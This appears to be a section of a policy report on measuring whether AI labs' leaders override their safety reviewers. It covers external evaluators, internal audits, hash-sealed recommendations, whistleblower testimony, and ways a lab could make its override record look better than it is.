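Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it depends on access Anthropic can withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic's rules for full external reviews exclude anyone with a relative, partner or housemate at the company, but not people with friends there.

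The objection that labs can withdraw access is the most serious one for measuring release decisions. A lab may not invite back an evaluator who reports an embarrassing override, so evaluators who expect this may not report it. A law that guaranteed access would largely remove that problem, so Amodei's November proposal partly answers a criticism of his September one. It would still matter who chose and paid the evaluators.

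Embedded evaluators would also need to be assigned to track whether leaders follow safety recommendations. In September, Amodei described their role as verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess models and training. Overriding a safety recommendation may not break any commitment, since OpenAI's leaders, for example, are allowed to do so. An evaluator could therefore report full compliance at a lab whose leaders ignored every objection. To prevent this, the evaluator's contract could require a yearly count of recommendations, changes and overrides.

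### Internal audit and sealed recommendations

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check how well a company's controls work and report directly to its board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance. A governance audit would cover safety committees, release gates and the controls on overrides. They rate it the cheapest of the three and the least disruptive to launches, and its findings stay current longest because committees change less often than models.

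An auditor would trace each launch from the first plan to the final decision and compare the official record with emails, meeting notes and earlier drafts. There are so few launches that the auditor might as well check them all, since a sample could easily miss omissions. If a lab left objections out of two of its 12 records, an auditor who checked four at random would have a 58 per cent chance of picking at least one of the two. Checking six would raise the chance to 77 per cent.

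Labs do not seem to do much auditing yet. Seven of the 12 companies in Stelling's study scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its main procedures. Such a review could confirm that the right two people had signed a Risk Report without checking whether they had pushed for changes to it.

The company's review of its own compliance in 2024 suggests what procedural checks tend to find. Among other lapses, it reported that one set of evaluations was three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These admissions are useful, but they provide little evidence of who influenced whom.

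Auditors could rely less on a lab's honesty if reviewers sealed their recommendations before leaders made a decision. A hash function makes this possible without revealing the text. It turns a document into a short string of characters, and changing even one comma produces a different string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the document. The procedure has three steps:

1. The reviewers add a long random number to their recommendation and calculate the hash.
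2. They publish the hash, or send it to an independent time-stamping service, before the leaders decide.
3. Later, the lab publishes the recommendation and the random number, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the text.

Without the random number, outsiders could guess the text by hashing a few likely sentences, such as "We recommend release", and seeing which one matched.

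A dishonest lab could seal two recommendations, one for release and one against, and later open whichever suited it. A public register with exactly one numbered seal for each planned release would prevent this. The lab could also refuse to open an awkward recommendation, which leaving a copy with an outside body would prevent. But a seal proves only that a text existed on a certain date, so it doesn't protect against reviewers toning down the text beforehand.

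### What insiders can add

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI shows both the value and the limits of insider testimony. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

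Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its protections. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

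He was unusually well placed to compare OpenAI's published safety reports with what happened inside the company. His account is good evidence that a senior employee thought launch schedules left too little time for safety work. It is much weaker evidence that leaders overrode reviewers, because the reported passages don't identify a launch that went ahead against a recommendation. Reviewers could have changed many of those 12 launches and still have been too rushed to do their work well. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle whether leaders overrode reviewers either, since a company can strengthen its safety practices while its leaders ignore advice.

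People who resign in protest are also an unrepresentative sample of staff. Satisfied colleagues rarely write essays, and unhappy ones may keep quiet to protect their careers. Bot Mutiny noted reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. The dismissals had no reported connection with Robinson's departure, but such dismissals may make other employees cautious about giving specifics.

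An employee's dated note about one launch would be more useful for measuring safety reviews' influence than a general judgment of the company's culture. SB 53 protects some employees who provide such information by prohibiting retaliation against staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or has violated the act. An employee who knew only that leaders had overruled the reviewers might not meet that test, and the protection does not cover reports to newspapers.

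Anthropic's policy covers more. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously, at least one recipient is an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board gets a summary every quarter. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. But the reporting system is for breaches of the policy, and an override may not be one. A lab could close this gap by making it a breach to leave an objection out of the record.

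### How a lab could game the record

Suppose a lab plans 12 releases in a year. Its reviewers object to four of them, and its leaders override two of the objections. The lab could bring its override rate down to zero in three steps:

| What the lab does | Objections recorded | Overrides recorded | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an honest record | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Persuades reviewers to rewrite one overridden objection as an approval with comments | 3 | 1 | 33% |
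| Also submits two models it never meant to release, and "heeds" the objections to them | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Also splits the last contested release in two | 5 | 0 | 0% |

A lab can appear to heed an objection by splitting a release in two. For example, reviewers might object to a model because it comes with a tool that lets it operate a user's computer. The lab launches the model without the tool and records that it heeded the objection. Three weeks later, it adds the tool as a minor update that gets only a brief check. Customers end up with the same product they would have had if the lab had openly overruled the objection, only slightly later.

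Softened objections are the hardest of the three to detect because the record contains no false statement. A manager may just ask a reviewer whether a concern is serious enough to write down. The best protection is for each reviewer to submit a separate opinion before any discussion, and for the lab to keep every draft. An auditor could also survey the reviewers in confidence. If four out of ten said they had opposed a release that the record shows as unanimously approved, the record would be misleading even if every document in it was genuine.

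A staged stop, in which a lab cancels a release it never intended to make, is easier to expose because preparing a real launch costs money. Before a launch, a lab reserves computing capacity, gives some customers early access and assigns staff to support them. If a lab did none of this for a model it cancelled, outsiders should not count the cancellation as a stop. For GPT-6.1 Astra, a launch plan sealed before the safety tests would have helped by confirming that OpenAI intended to release the model in October and on what terms.

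Outsiders could handle split releases with a fixed rule. If a lab launches without a feature that reviewers objected to, then adds it within, say, 90 days without a new recommendation, the two releases count as one and the objection counts as overridden. The rule would sometimes be unfair to a lab that had solved the problem in the meantime, but the lab could avoid this by asking its reviewers to review the feature again.

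### Would publication make reviewers less candid?

The main objection to disclosure is that reviewers will stop writing what they think if they expect the public to read it. They might choose bland words, voice disagreements only in conversation, or let lawyers edit their drafts. A published record of leaders overriding a reviewer would also help anyone who sued the company after an accident, so leaders would have a strong reason to discourage written objections. For a similar reason, American freedom-of-information law lets government agencies withhold much of the advice that officials receive before a decision.

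The FDA's experience suggests that reviewers will still object sometimes when their views are published. Its advisers vote in public under their own names, and they still opposed about 30 per cent of new drugs. Its staff know that the agency will publish their reviews if it approves a drug, yet about a quarter of the approval files in MacGregor's study contained a recorded disagreement. Nobody knows how many more disagreements staff would have recorded if their reviews had stayed private. FDA advisers also risk less by objecting than a lab's reviewers do, since most of them work outside the agency.

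Publication can discourage dissent, and so can a leader who announces a view early, as happened with eteplirsen. Requiring leaders to answer objections in writing might make reviewers more willing to object, because they could expect a response. In a lawsuit, a court can usually order a company to hand over relevant internal documents whether or not it has published them, so the legal risk comes mainly from keeping records. But a lab that kept none would find it hard to defend its decisions.

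The objection is stronger against publishing named opinions immediately than against the record itself. A lab could give the full record to an auditor or regulator straight away, and a year later publish a version that gives the number of dissenters but not their names. Outsiders need only that number to calculate the vote margin. The delay would matter little to them, since they would need several years of decisions from most labs before they could learn much from an override rate. But a year would be too long to wait when a particular release was dangerous, so the auditor or regulator would need permission to raise the alarm sooner.
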